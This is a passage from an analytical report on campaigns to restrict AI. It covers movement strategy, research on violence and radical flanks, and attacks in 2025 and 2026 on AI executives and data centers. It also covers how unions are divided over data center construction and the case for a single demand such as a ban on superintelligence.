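Leicht thinks a mass movement would lose this flexibility, because members treat a change of demand as a betrayal. Researchers are still learning which AI policies are useful, and a movement built a few years ago around a particular limit on computing power would now be demanding something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction has fallen. A movement to reduce that risk therefore has no agreed way to tell when to change its demands.

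He also expects other causes to take the movement over. Fear of extinction has not drawn large crowds on its own, so he thinks organizers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and their concerns will gradually become the movement's agenda. The October walkout gives this prediction some support. Its partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* included the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United, and some of the signs outside OpenAI were about data centers' water use. But other causes did not take Irreplaceable over, since the climate activists, civil rights leaders and unions who founded it in August intended it to be broad. PauseAI has tried to prevent drift by binding its chapters to a charter and keeping the right to withdraw its name from them.

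Leicht's most original objection is that organizing could weaken existing public support. He believes senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because they thought the opposition to it was spontaneous. If the moratorium's supporters had been able to trace that opposition to AI safety funders, he argues, senators would have given it less weight. The campaigns' opponents have since made this accusation. Sacks, for example, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The accusation does not seem to have done much damage so far, since politicians and companies have still responded to public concern.

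Leicht recommends separate organizations that each speak for a particular group, such as Encode for young people, instead of one large movement. Artists could campaign on copyright and workers on jobs. If one organization behaved badly, the damage to the rest would be smaller.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab is more hopeful about confrontation. She told Transformer about Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but, according to the lab's research, made home insulation a much more prominent issue and helped moderate groups win policy changes. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Insulate Britain and the moderates both wanted better-insulated homes, so attention to the problem helped both. A legislator whom PauseAI convinces that AI could kill everyone still has to choose between a pause and testing, and may decide that testing is not enough.

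Many prominent scientists agree with some of the activists' aims but stay away from their protests. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and supported SB 1047, but has worked mainly through research, scientific reports and advice to governments. Activists have sometimes widened this distance. In April 2025 a protester started shouting at an event where Bengio was appearing. Transformer lists the incident among Stop AI's clashes with the AI safety field. Such public clashes may help Bengio by showing officials that he and Stop AI are not part of the same movement. Policy organizations that share funders or staff with the activists have a harder time showing that they are separate.

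## Violence, guilt by association and repression

When a few people use violence, the whole movement can lose participants and public support, and the authorities can gain a reason to watch or prosecute people who did nothing violent. These effects can reinforce one another, because surveillance makes recruiting harder and a small movement is easier to repress.

### Armed groups alongside peaceful campaigns

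Chenoweth and Schock tested whether armed groups help peaceful ones, using 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Campaigns succeeded in 22 of the 48 cases where an armed group was active in the same country (46 percent) and in 35 of the 58 where none was (60 percent). With so few cases, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. They also found no significant effect of armed flanks after adjusting for democracy, population and other differences between countries.

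The damage may be greater when the violence comes from inside the movement. Campaigns whose own members took up arms succeeded 41 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for campaigns that only shared a country with a separate armed group. Even the 41 percent figure is weak evidence of harm, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9 percent of the time and the effect was not significant in the fuller models.

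The clearer finding is that campaigns with an armed flank drew fewer people, about 50,000 at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for other campaigns in countries of similar population. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so armed groups may do harm indirectly by reducing participation. That harm looks modest, because by Chenoweth and Schock's estimates, halving participation would lower a campaign's chance of success by only a few percentage points.

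Low turnout could also be a cause of armed flanks rather than an effect, since impatient members of a movement that cannot draw crowds have a reason to take up arms. Chenoweth and Schock therefore examined four campaigns in which low turnout could not have produced the armed group. Armed flanks seriously damaged the campaigns in Burma in 1988 and South Africa from 1952 to 1961, both of which failed. They both helped and hurt the campaigns in the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and South Africa from 1983 to 1994, which succeeded.

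*The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2023), a later review of the research, concludes that organized armed violence appears to reduce a peaceful movement's chances of success, while unarmed violence has more ambiguous effects. Neither finding applies straightforwardly to AI, because the campaigns in the 2015 study mostly faced repressive governments, while groups seeking to restrict AI want elected governments to pass laws.

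### Riots and the 1968 election

American protest in the 1960s is a closer comparison. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Violence that protesters started lowered the Democratic share.

Places with riots differed from places without them in many ways that also affect voting, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests on the 1968 election. Rain in April keeps people off the streets but has no obvious effect on how they vote in November. He estimated that violent protests moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent. He then simulated the election 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon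 in about 75 percent of the simulations. This result is less certain than it appears, because the simulation allowed for only a narrow range around one estimate of the protests' effect.

News coverage probably explains much of the difference. Newspapers wrote about rights when police attacked peaceful protesters, but about riots when protesters started the violence, whatever the police had done. A few violent protesters can therefore change what the press reports about everyone else's demands.

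The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Blei quotes, warns against applying these results directly to the present. Racial tension was close to its 20th-century peak in those years, and the destruction was far greater than in recent protests. Violence over AI has involved a few individuals and small groups, so any effect on voters is likely to be much smaller.

### Evidence that violence can work

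The evidence usually cited that violence can help is Gamson's finding that protest groups willing to use force did better than the average for his sample, which Fuller gives as a 49 percent success rate. But the comparison depends on only a handful of violent groups. Gamson also thought that groups tended to turn violent when they were already strong and confident, so their strength may explain both the violence and the success.

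The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalyzed Gamson's data in 1980 and argued that tactics mattered much less than national crises and whether a group wanted to replace the people in power. Wasow also advises caution because Gamson suggested that violence might work only where public sentiment already excused it, and because the data end in 1945, before riots could be televised nationwide.

Other research finds that officials made concessions after the unrest of the 1960s. Wasow cites studies in which officials responded with more welfare spending and support for affirmative action, and others that found more spending on police. These findings are compatible with a backlash among voters, because officials may make concessions to calm one city while voters elsewhere elect people who promise to restore order.

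### The Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) began in Britain in 1992 and became known in the United States for burning property its members thought harmed nature. Its most famous arson, at the Vail ski resort in Colorado in 1998, caused about $12 million in damage. Its attacks killed nobody. The ELF had no formal membership or leaders, so moderate environmentalists had no one to negotiate with and no way to restrain it.

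The government treated the arsons as terrorism. In 2005 a senior FBI official called environmental and animal rights extremism the country's leading domestic terrorism threat, and late that year the FBI began arresting ELF members in an investigation called Operation Backfire. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten people to between about three and thirteen years in prison, adding time for terrorism in some cases.

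The FBI also investigated activists who had not committed arson. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that some of these investigations, including those of people at Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, had weak grounds or went on too long. The FBI had also classified some nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism. The inspector general did not find that the FBI had chosen the groups for their political views.

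The ELF was only one cause of this scrutiny. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the FBI was expanding its counterterrorism work and would probably have investigated some activists anyway. The arsons made it easier to justify treating environmental protest as a security matter. Security writers now connect that period to violence against AI. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*, for instance, treats both as part of a long American history of anti-technology extremism, though it cautions that this extremism is not a single ideology.

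### Attacks and threats over AI

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he suggested abandoning nonviolence. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

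On April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco home, injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly tried to set on fire. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). They say he was carrying a document that described a plan to kill Altman and referred to humanity's "impending extinction". Within a week there was also gunfire at Altman's home, according to *Rising Anti-AI Sentiment Ignites Violent Attacks Against Tech Leaders, Local Officials*.

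Other attacks had no apparent connection to fears of extinction. On April 6, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data center in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* cites a Princeton research group that in one year had recorded at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centers. Online threats to sabotage data centers were already increasing in 2025, according to The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025).

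In November 2025, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in France (Lubrano 2026). In September 2026, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the offices of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and at another AI company nearby. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which suggests that the attackers may have little in common with the rest of the movement.

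The Montreal vandalism involved ten people, so it cannot show how the public feels about AI, although Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, calls it a microcosm of popular feeling against AI. Similarly, the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that the two April cases do not on their own establish a unified movement. The attackers had different grievances, and the French cell belonged to an anarchist tradition much older than the current campaigns.

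### How campaigners tried to separate themselves

PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home, but it had to explain why the suspect had been on its public online forum. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*, he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He had no role in the organization and had attended none of its events. After the attack, PauseAI banned him, and a moderator began deleting his messages before colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

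Moreno-Gama had joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. Stop AI announced that it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence. Valerie Sizemore, one of the current leaders, told Goldman that some members worried about being associated with the attack.

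The attack took up lawful campaigners' time. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organization, was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. In between, she answered questions about the firebombing.

In the Austrian experiment, moderates became more popular when they criticized radicals. Condemning a lone attacker probably helps less. Everyone condemned this attacker, including Altman's company, so condemnation did little to distinguish one group from another. PauseAI also has to distance itself from violence while other organizations are trying to distance themselves from PauseAI.

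### How opponents and the police responded

Some of the industry's supporters blamed the wider movement within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" needed to look seriously at what they had "helped incite". Chris Lehane of OpenAI also used the term "doomers". PauseAI called such attacks on AI safety advocacy opportunistic.

Altman was more conciliatory. He said he sympathized with people who distrust technology but asked for calmer "rhetoric and tactics". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also criticized incendiary rhetoric about AI. Without accusing anyone of a crime, such statements put pressure on lawful groups to soften their warnings.

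The security response has gone beyond prosecuting individual suspects. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centers have been tracking what they call "anti-tech extremism", according to SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Backlash Grows* (2026), which summarizes documents that Wired obtained. Large AI companies have been hiring national security and counterterrorism experts, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* (2026).

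A category as loose as "anti-tech extremism" could easily come to include peaceful groups, and watching for attacks would then become spying on them. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) warns that treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security problem is dangerous. AlterNet quotes him as saying of the authorities' response so far, "Something tells me that we're not off to a great start."

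Most people may encounter the police through local disputes. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, found that officials were facing threats while police were arresting residents at public meetings. Someone who speaks out of turn at a zoning hearing has little in common with someone who shoots at a council member's house. If frightened officials treat them alike, the shooting will have harmed the movement in a way that opinion polls would not measure.

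Veilleux-Lepage draws a more hopeful lesson for moderates in *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes its conclusion that making AI companies more accountable is also a counterterrorism measure, because it leaves fewer people with grievances they cannot pursue lawfully. Abrams (2026) likewise treats stronger democracy as the remedy in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*.

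This argument gives legislators a security reason to pass the rules that moderates already want, which would be a positive radical flank effect. The argument holds only if those rules would reduce the violence. They might keep a resident who feels ignored by the council from turning to violence, but audits may not satisfy someone convinced that advanced AI will kill everyone. Legislators may also refuse to act because they don't want to seem to reward an attack.

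### What happened to support afterward

The movement did not collapse after April. In September most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast, and in November PauseAI held its largest rally. But support might still have grown faster without the attacks. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the company statements of September also gave people new reasons to worry about AI, which could have hidden any damage the attacks did.

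The attacks may also have had more effect on people deciding whether to join the movement than on people answering a poll. People who go to a protest risk being associated with whoever else turns up, a risk they don't take by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. Chenoweth and Schock's results suggest that violence harms movements mainly by discouraging people from joining.

### Whether warnings of extinction invite violence

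Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Followers who believe that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that no lawful action can stop them, may see attacking those executives as self-defense.

A message can be dangerous even if it affects very few of its listeners. As a hypothetical example, if a warning reached 100 million people and moved one in 20 million to violence, it would produce five attackers. It is therefore a weak defense to point out that nearly all people who fear extinction are peaceful.

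Research gives the charge some support. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (Jordyn Abrams, GNET, 2026) cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association does not show that the fear causes the support, since people who distrust institutions may be prone to both. Expressing support for violence in a survey is also very different from committing it.

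Abrams distinguishes extremists whose main goal is to destroy technology from those who use anger at technology to recruit for another cause. Toning down warnings about extinction would do little about the second group or the person who shot at Gibson's house. In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, McCabe (2026) examines the same problem in light of how earlier terrorist causes emerged.

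Campaigners reply that AI executives have given similar warnings. Altman has said that AI could lead to mass destruction, so if frightening predictions are to blame, the companies share the responsibility. The industry's optimism may contribute too. Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) warn that presenting AI as both disruptive and inevitable can create desperation.

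PauseAI defends itself mainly by answering the second half of the attacker's reasoning, that no lawful action can work. It argues that protests and lobbying give frightened people something constructive to do, and that without an organized movement they would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks a movement prevented. The argument also depends on the movement making visible progress.

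The disagreement is partly about whether the warnings are true. People who think extinction is a remote fantasy will see a small risk of violence as needless, while those who share Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk will think keeping quiet is far more dangerous. Campaigners need to take care over how they speak in either case. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks it is wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks but wants it to work actively to prevent radicalization.

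That work may require more than banning people. Stop AI's warning to Moreno-Gama kept talk of violence off its forum, and he left. A ban protects the group's reputation, but it also cuts a potentially dangerous person off from people who share his fears and might talk him out of acting on them.

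## Unions, environmentalists and data centers

Unions are an obvious ally for campaigns to restrict AI, which could replace many of their members. American environmentalists have tried for half a century to build cross-class coalitions, in which unions ally with mainly middle-class organizations. They have often lost the support of construction unions over projects those unions wanted to build. Data centers have now divided organized labor in the same way.

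### What coalitions need to form and last

*Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) reviews dozens of studies of how separate organizations come to work together. A shared threat is often the reason. In Cleveland, for example, class had divided the local chapters of the National Organization for Women, but they united when anti-abortion activists tried to close the city's clinics.

Earlier ties help determine who joins a coalition. Past collaborations and the personal connections of five activists explain which groups entered Win Without War, which opposed the Iraq war. Bridge-builders are people two constituencies both trust, and they can make one side's case to the other. When day care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organizations never joined them, partly because nobody inside those organizations spoke up for the strikers.

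Coalitions also take money and staff time. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years and relied largely on unions for staff and communications. It collapsed when that support declined and its members' disagreements grew. A coalition can also fall apart when the threat recedes, as an American antiwar coalition did after Democrats won the White House.

It is less clear how closely the partners' aims must agree. In 2010, Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke compared earlier studies and found that compatible beliefs were sometimes enough to produce a coalition. But in the late 19th century, farmers, temperance campaigners and a consumers' league worked together for clean food for different reasons. The farmers blamed Eastern big business, while the temperance campaigners thought impure food led people to drink. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that loose alliances need less agreement than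 those whose members meet regularly and plan together. AI groups can therefore sign the same letter without agreeing on why AI is dangerous, but would find it harder to run a joint campaign.

Fred Rose's *Coalitions Across the Class Divide* (2000) explains why unions and middle-class activists struggle to cooperate closely. Professionals have a lot of independence at work, and their politics tends to rest on values and persuasion. Manual workers usually answer to managers whose interests conflict with their own, so their organizations bargain over interests, with clear leaders and formal rules. Environmentalists may then see unions as selfish, while union members may see environmentalists as people who can stand on principle because their own jobs are not at risk. Warnings of extinction fit the middle-class pattern, since they appeal to an interest that everyone shares. An electrician offered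 two years' work on a data center also has a personal interest in seeing it built.

Brian Obach's *Labor and the Environmental Movement* (2004) emphasizes the range of an organization's aims. A union that works on health care, civil rights and public spending has many possible points of agreement with an environmental group. A union that concentrates on winning work for its trade has few, and a dispute over a single project can outweigh them. In his study of the Wisconsin network, Obach also found that working together led organizations to take up issues on which they had had no position. A group's aims can therefore broaden, though this takes time.

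### Timber, trade and the Keystone XL pipeline

In the 1980s some members of Earth First!, a radical environmental group, drove metal spikes into trees to make them dangerous to saw. In 1987 a blade hit a spike at a mill in Cloverdale, California, and badly injured a worker, George Alexander. Nobody established who had put the spike there, but timber workers had good reason to think environmentalists did not care about their safety.

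In 1990 Judi Bari, a former union organizer and a leader of Earth First! in northern California, publicly renounced tree-spiking, a tactic that could kill timber workers. She argued that the timber companies were cutting so fast that they would destroy the jobs along with the forest. She also helped set up a local of the Industrial Workers of the World that took up mill workers' safety complaints. Some workers supported her, but most did not join. Renouncing tree-spiking removed one reason for workers to distrust environmentalists, but it did not provide loggers with other jobs.

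Unions and environmentalists formed a larger alliance when they had the same opponent. The company Maxxam owned Pacific Lumber, which was logging old redwoods, and controlled Kaiser Aluminum, which locked out about 3,000 steelworkers in January 1999. Steelworkers and forest activists founded a joint organization that year. In November they joined a protest of at least 40,000 people against a World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle. Unions feared that trade agreements would eliminate jobs, while environmentalists feared that the agreements would override environmental laws, including protections for sea turtles.

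Unions and environmentalists cooperated only loosely in Seattle, despite signs celebrating "Teamsters and turtles". Union marshals steered their march away from the streets where other activists were blocking delegates. The trade talks collapsed, mainly because governments disagreed. By 2001 the Teamsters were lobbying for oil drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, which environmentalists were fighting to stop. The two groups could still oppose the same trade rules, but they disagreed on energy.

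In 2006, the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club tried to form a more durable coalition by founding the BlueGreen Alliance to promote clean energy jobs. Its first director, David Foster, was a steelworkers' leader who had helped build the alliance against Maxxam, and he fits Rose's description of a bridge-builder. Other unions joined, including the Laborers' International Union, which represents construction workers.

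Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry oil from Canada, then split the alliance's members. Environmental groups made it a symbol of the fight against climate change, while the Laborers wanted to build it. The State Department later estimated that the pipeline would provide about 3,900 one-year construction jobs and 50 jobs once it was running. The alliance took no position, but some of its member unions backed President Obama when he rejected the pipeline's permit in January 2012. The Laborers quit within days, and their president called the Sierra Club and the NRDC "job killers". The BlueGreen Alliance survived by focusing on issues its remaining members agreed on.

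### Construction unions and nuclear power

Construction unions had already had a similar dispute over nuclear power. Building a single plant could employ thousands of their members for years, and in the 1970s the unions campaigned for more plants, against opposition from groups such as the Clamshell Alliance.

Other unions dissented, some much earlier. In 1956 the United Auto Workers and two other unions challenged the permit for a reactor near Detroit because they thought the reactor was unsafe. A federal appeals court ruled for them in 1960, but the reactor company and the government appealed, and the Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1961. The machinists and the mine workers later questioned nuclear expansion, and both supported a union conference on safe energy and full employment in Pittsburgh in 1980. The mine workers also had a stake in the issue because nuclear plants competed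 with coal.

These dissenters gave antinuclear campaigners working-class allies but did not win over the construction unions. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, mainly because costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The construction unions lost the work anyway, and might have gained more from a plan for other projects than from defending every plant.

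### Why construction unions want data centers

*Construction's Data Center Gamble* (Erlich 2026) reports that spending on data center construction tripled in two years and reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026. Over 24 months, it totaled $133 billion. Mills Rodrigo reports that without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8 percent lower than a year earlier.

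Data centers still account for only 9 percent of private nonresidential construction spending, but some union locals depend on them heavily. In Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026), an apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, says data centers make up 60 percent of her local's work.

Construction workers must find a new job each time they finish a building, so a project that lasts for years is especially valuable to them. Erlich adds that overtime can push annual pay into six figures, and that the hours worked bring money into the unions' training, health and retirement funds. In the commentary *The time is now to embrace data centers*, Hutsell (2026), a Boilermakers official, puts more weight on the power plants that data centers need, which provide much of his members' work.

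In some places, members are less enthusiastic than their leaders. Erlich describes the projects as generally well managed, but workers from nine locals complained to Labor Notes about conditions on site. One electrician was working 58-hour weeks in crowded rooms, and the Columbus apprentice said her site had almost no experienced workers to train her. Both used pseudonyms because union officers did not want members to criticize the projects publicly. Labor Notes is a magazine for union activists, so the people it interviews may be unusually critical.

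AI companies have strengthened their ties with construction unions through formal agreements. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. In April it announced a labor agreement for the campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan, and in August it made a deal with Meta. Google launched a $50 million program to train more than 300,000 workers with help from union training centers. That is less than $170 per worker, which can pay for only a small part of their training.

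The companies get political support in return. Union members often answer residents' complaints at packed town meetings, which technology executives rarely do, according to Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026). Some unions have threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*.

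In September, trade unions including the electrical workers and plumbers joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a new alliance. It presents itself as a way to work with governments on data center standards (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*), but it also fights moratoriums. The alliance meets the conditions for a lasting coalition better than most coalitions against AI do, because its partners face the same threat, want the same data centers built, already work together and have plenty of money.

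### Unions whose members AI could replace

Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, Labor Notes and Mills Rodrigo report these positions:

| Union or federation | What it wants |
|---|---|
| North America's Building Trades Unions | More data centers, with union labor |
| Office and Professional Employees International Union | Limits on data centers |
| National Nurses United and the Association of Flight Attendants | Limits on data centers, mostly to fight automation, surveillance and union-busting |
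| Teamsters | A human safety operator in every robotaxi and self-driving truck |
| American Federation of Teachers | Training in AI for teachers, and no national moratorium |
| AFL-CIO | State limits on workplace surveillance and on AI making health care decisions without human oversight |

Writers and actors have relied mainly on contracts. After long strikes in 2023, Hollywood writers won a rule that studios cannot require them to use AI, and actors won rights to consent and payment when studios make digital copies of them. These agreements protect the workers they cover but do not limit data center construction.

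The AFL-CIO has members on both sides of the data center dispute. Leaders at its June convention called for significant AI regulation but also saw opportunities for union labor to build data centers, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Workplace rules are the federation's safest demand because they don't threaten construction jobs.

The teachers' union is harder for Obach's theory to explain. It has broad aims and many allies, as he would expect, but those allies include the three technology companies that are paying $23 million for its teacher training center, according to The Real News Network. Broad aims make it easier to find allies, but they don't determine which side of a dispute those allies will be on.

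Two opinion articles made the argument public. In August, Don Slaiman of an electrical workers' local near Washington, D.C., wrote in the *New York Times* that data centers were "the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers." He argued that if unions refuse the work, it will go to states where unions are weaker. In September, Tyler Turner, president of the office employees' union, replied in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible.

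Slaiman's argument, like the one about competition with China, is strong against a ban in one place but weaker against restrictions that cover many places. A national moratorium would stop the work from moving to another state, though companies could still build abroad. The construction unions would also lose more work than under any local ban.

Local bans do little for Turner's members either. An office worker in Ohio can lose her job to an AI model running in Texas, so keeping data centers out of Ohio does not protect her. To slow automation much, restrictions would have to be broad enough to make computing scarce or expensive. Until then, office workers' best reason to support a local moratorium is the bargaining power it might give them with the companies.

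### Whether job losses could unite labor

*Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, proposes that people who fear extinction should use anger about job losses to win a ban on advanced AI. Mass unemployment could draw labor movements around the world and small businesses threatened by AI into the campaign. Workers would demand a ban to keep their jobs, and the ban would also protect humanity from more dangerous systems.

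Sterri and Skjelbred think this would work only if the losses came quickly. If they came slowly, governments could calm people with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to retrain. Campaigners might therefore have to tolerate rapid automation, or even support policies that speed it up. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious and could bring authoritarian governments to power. They also acknowledge that nobody could credibly organize workers against AI after doing nothing to protect them. They suggest that some people in the AI safety community accelerate automation while others build the coalition, though they concede that the plan could be self-defeating if it became public.

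The plan would probably fail for the reason they give. Coalitions depend on trust, and a union would be right to reject partners whose colleagues had wanted its members to lose their jobs. Rapid automation might not unite labor anyway, because it would increase demand for data centers and give construction unions more work, at least at first. The proposal makes more sense without the attempt to accelerate automation. Campaigners could oppose harmful automation now and have a common demand ready in case of large job losses.

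### Moratoriums and the November ballot

Opponents of data centers have been winning without the construction unions. In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86 percent to 14, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a state moratorium, but her successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. Labor Notes reports that five states have suspended approvals, 14 more are considering doing so, and about 700 cities and counties have passed bans or pauses.

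The local votes on November 3 were even more lopsided. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 measures and finds that voters chose restrictions in all but one. Labor Notes, writing a month later, counts 46 and also finds one exception. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures in Trapnell's count. Some towns there banned all data centers, while others banned only those that would use more than 25 megawatts.

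These places may have been unusually hostile to data centers, since someone had to care enough to get the question on the ballot. But statewide and national polls also found majority opposition. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before the election, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. A national survey in August found that 75 percent of Americans opposed data centers.

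Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes winning candidates for governor and senator who had called for moratoriums, but cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. The local measures are clearer evidence, but mainly of voters' views on data centers, since many voters could have opposed one in their own county and still supported the same AI if it ran elsewhere. The votes give campaigners for AI restrictions possible allies, but they don't show that those allies want to restrict AI.

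### What each side would have to give up

Governments and companies have tried two main ways to make environmental limits acceptable to unions. The first is to guarantee income or jobs to the workers who lose out. When Congress expanded Redwood National Park in 1978, it paid benefits to timber workers who lost their jobs. Germany closed its last hard-coal mines in 2018 without compulsory layoffs, mostly through early retirement and transfers. In 2016 the utility that owns Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant, joined with the plant's electrical workers' union and environmental groups to propose closing it by 2025 and spending about $350 million to retain and retrain staff. In 2022 California decided to keep the plant open instead because it feared power shortages.

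Guarantees work best when everyone knows who will lose their job and when, as with a mine or power plant that has a payroll. A moratorium cancels work that nobody has started, so the fair substitute for a construction worker's lost work is another project, such as housing or power lines, and someone has to pay for it. For office workers, it can be hard to prove that AI caused a layoff. The United States had a similar program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and it had to investigate each group's claim. It stopped certifying new groups in 2022.

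The second remedy is to attach labor standards to projects. A 2022 federal law gave clean-energy projects five times the basic tax credit if they paid prevailing local wages and employed apprentices, though Congress cut back many of those credits in 2025. In a broader bargain in Illinois in 2021, environmentalists got deadlines for closing coal plants, and unions got labor agreements on large renewable projects and subsidies to keep nuclear plants running.

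Labor standards alone would do little to unite the unions over AI. Good wages on data center projects give construction unions another reason to defend the projects but do nothing for office workers. Money for the community may not be enough to win its support either. A developer in Maryland offered $110 million for local schools and amenities, but politicians there still put the project on hold.

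A workable bargain would have to include all three groups. Instead of supporting every project that hires their members, construction unions would back only those that pay for their own power and get no special tax breaks. They would also help office and care unions win limits on AI at work. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public opposition gives construction unions leverage to make demands of the companies, including on job protection. The construction unions would risk losing some work and the companies' goodwill.

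Office and care unions would give up their demand to stop data center construction everywhere. In exchange, construction unions would support them in statehouses, which might help them more than a local ban would.

Under a compromise, environmentalists would accept some new data centers, and the Boilermakers would have to accept fewer gas-fired plants to power them. The gas plants could be the hardest point to settle because there would be so many. Labor Notes cites an estimate that those proposed for data centers would nearly double the number in the country.

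Neighbors opposed to data centers won almost every vote in November, so they have the least reason to compromise. Labor Notes reports that a few top construction union officers have begun to compromise, which suggests the losses have weakened their side's confidence. If developers run out of places to build, the construction unions may need a deal more than their opponents do.

Existential-risk groups would gain little from any of this, because a data center with union electricians, clean power and no tax break can train the same models as any other.

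## One shared demand: the nuclear freeze and the call to ban superintelligence

A bargain between unions and environmentalists over data centers would have many parts, each giving someone a reason to leave. Organizers can avoid that problem by making one simple demand. In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, and most Americans agreed. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence took a similar approach to AI by calling for a ban on superintelligence.

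### Why broad demands are easy to endorse

The fewer demands a coalition's members have to agree on, the more groups can join. Suppose nine in ten groups would accept each demand, and objections to different demands are unrelated. A coalition with one demand could attract 90 percent of the groups, one with five demands 59 percent, and one with ten 35 percent. In practice, the same groups tend to object to several demands, so the losses would usually be smaller.

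Officials also find broad demands easy to endorse. If a demand doesn't specify who must do what, and by when, a senator can support it in a speech and vote the other way on the budget. A short demand can still be specific. For example, anyone can check whether a senator met the demand "Vote against preemption." Demands become weak when organizers leave out whatever their members disagree about, which is often the part that would force someone to act.

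The table applies this to the AI groups' six main demands. Its entries are guesses at how groups and officials would react, based on the positions the groups have already taken.

| Demand | Who might leave | How an official could endorse it without acting |
|---|---|---|
| State laws free from preemption | Almost nobody, though some safety groups might trade it for federal audits | Difficult, because votes on preemption are public |
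| Licensing and testing | Few, unless the rules are strict enough to stop development | Accept voluntary tests |
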